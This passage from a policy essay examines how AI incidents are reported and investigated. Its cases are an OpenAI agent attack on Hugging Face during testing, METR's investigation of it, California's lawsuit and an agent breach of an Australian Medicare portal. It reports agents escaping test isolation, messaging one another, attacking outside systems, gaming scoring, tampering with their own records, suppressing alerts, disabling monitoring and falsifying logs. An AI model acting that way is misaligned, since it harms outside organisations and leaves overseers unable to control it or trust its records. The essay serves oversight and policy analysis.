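| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal consumer-protection law |
| 16 November | California's Attorney General | Sued OpenAI | State unfair-competition and nuisance law |

Hugging Face, the victim, had to do the first job itself. It shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing, KQED reported. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that the FBI already knew by the time OpenAI noticed.

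#### The outside investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing to an accident report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI initially planned only one visit, but invited them back and provided more data after they pointed out gaps. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

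The investigations found causes that test designers can address. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Locking up the answers wouldn't remove that motive.

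OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

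METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledged that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because an airline can't refuse to have its crash investigated.

#### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

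OpenAI's record on other incidents is weaker. Earlier in the year, its agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If both figures count the same kind of event, more than 50 had not been made public.

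#### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance by running dangerous tests without enough protection. The state wants the court to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The changes in practice would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

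OpenAI's spokesman replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The federal inquiry also rests on consumer law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had opened the inquiry that summer and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

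Consumer law is poorly suited to finding causes. Lawyers will ask whether OpenAI's statements about safety misled people, and the parties could settle that question without anyone explaining why the agents escaped. The threat of penalties also makes a company guarded. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. METR, which couldn't penalise anybody, received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. The complaint is one side's account, but the aviation rules would lead one to expect this contrast.

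### The Australian Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety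 Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The delays added up to about three months. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim. The government then took nine days to pass the information on internally. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. Better monitoring would have helped with the first, and a staffed emergency contact with the third.

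Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Jobs that nobody had

Several organisations could penalise OpenAI or study what it chose to show them. Nobody had these other jobs:

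- **Receiving a compulsory report.** Neither incident seems to have triggered a duty under an AI law to notify a government.
- **Warning the victims.** Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and Australia depended on an email to a public inbox.
- **Stopping the tests.** No American regulator could order OpenAI to suspend similar experiments until it had fixed the problem, as the FAA can ground an aircraft. California had to ask a court, four months later.
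- **Investigating without permission.** The outside investigators could choose neither the dates nor the subjects, and the prosecutors who could compel evidence were building a case.
- **Following up.** Nobody has to answer METR's findings, check OpenAI's fixes or make sure that other developers look for impossible tasks in their own tests.

Certifiers also played no part. No certificate seems to have covered the safety of OpenAI's testing environment, so there was none to suspend. A consumer mark wouldn't have helped, because the agents were running in experiments, not in a product anyone had bought.

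### Existing reporting duties

The main laws differ in how fast a developer has to report and to whom.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
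| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
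| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |

Wilson Sonsini compares the states' reporting deadlines, and Davis Polk, another law firm, identifies the recipient of New York's reports as a financial regulator. That choice is surprising, though the regulator has experience supervising reluctant companies. California also accepts reports from the public through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

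The definition of an incident matters more than deadlines. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the Illinois Act. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

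Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody was hurt, so the first three categories don't fit. The fourth might, because the agents tampered with their own records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state would have to argue that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable.

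Outsiders can't check how the state applies the definition, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Lawmakers and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary without names. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which sounds much closer to the fourth category. The public has no way to know whether OpenAI filed a report.

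California's law also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI could have complied by informing only a state office in Sacramento. The Paris Declaration's pledge to share information about serious incidents might eventually fill that gap, but neither Australia nor the United States was a listed signatory.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The simplest way would be to copy aviation and require reports of dangerous events that hurt nobody. Reports should cover any case in which an agent leaves its test environment and enters someone else's computer, whatever it does there. The state could ask for a few lines within 72 hours and a full account later, so that engineers aren't writing long reports while an attack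 is still under way.

### Should there be an AI investigation board?

According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. A permanent board with legal powers would go further by choosing its own cases and demanding evidence.

Such a board could compare incidents across companies. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and a common cause would be easier to find if one body held all the records. The board could also criticise governments, for instance for setting a reporting threshold that misses the most informative events or for leaving an inbox unmonitored at night.

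CEPA published a proposal to make the British AI Security Institute responsible for handling incidents, arguing that it is respected in both Washington and Brussels. The institute has the expertise, but Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents in its own tests created fake online identities to get into secure systems. It would therefore sometimes have to investigate itself, and it couldn't compel evidence from a company in San Francisco.

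The objections to a new board are serious. It would compete for the few people who can do this work, and it couldn't investigate everything if one developer alone had more than 80 incidents. Its reports might reveal trade secrets or information useful to attackers. The evidence is also harder to read than flight recorder data. METR had so many long records that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

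A board could issue urgent warnings within weeks and explain the underlying causes later, so speed is less of a problem than it seems. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish an investigation, by which time a developer may have replaced its models several times, but METR published its findings 44 days after the end of the period it studied.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which opened in 2022, drew its members from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, but it still called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in a 2024 report. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Ending the board's work did not require a vote in Congress because an executive order had created it.

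An AI investigation board therefore seems worth creating if legislators will establish it by statute, give it subpoena power, give its members fixed terms and require regulators to answer its recommendations within 90 days. A board without those features would add little to what METR can already do by invitation. The board could start with a few dozen staff and perhaps five investigations a year, and borrow specialists who had no part in the tests or the product under investigation. Its reports should not be used in damages suits, but prosecutors should be able to collect the underlying records themselves, so that a company can't hide evidence by giving it to the board first.

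Legislators can already require developers to keep records that their agents can't alter, even before an investigation board exists. The first investigators of AI incidents will need those records. Airliners carried crash-protected recorders years before Congress made the Safety Board independent.
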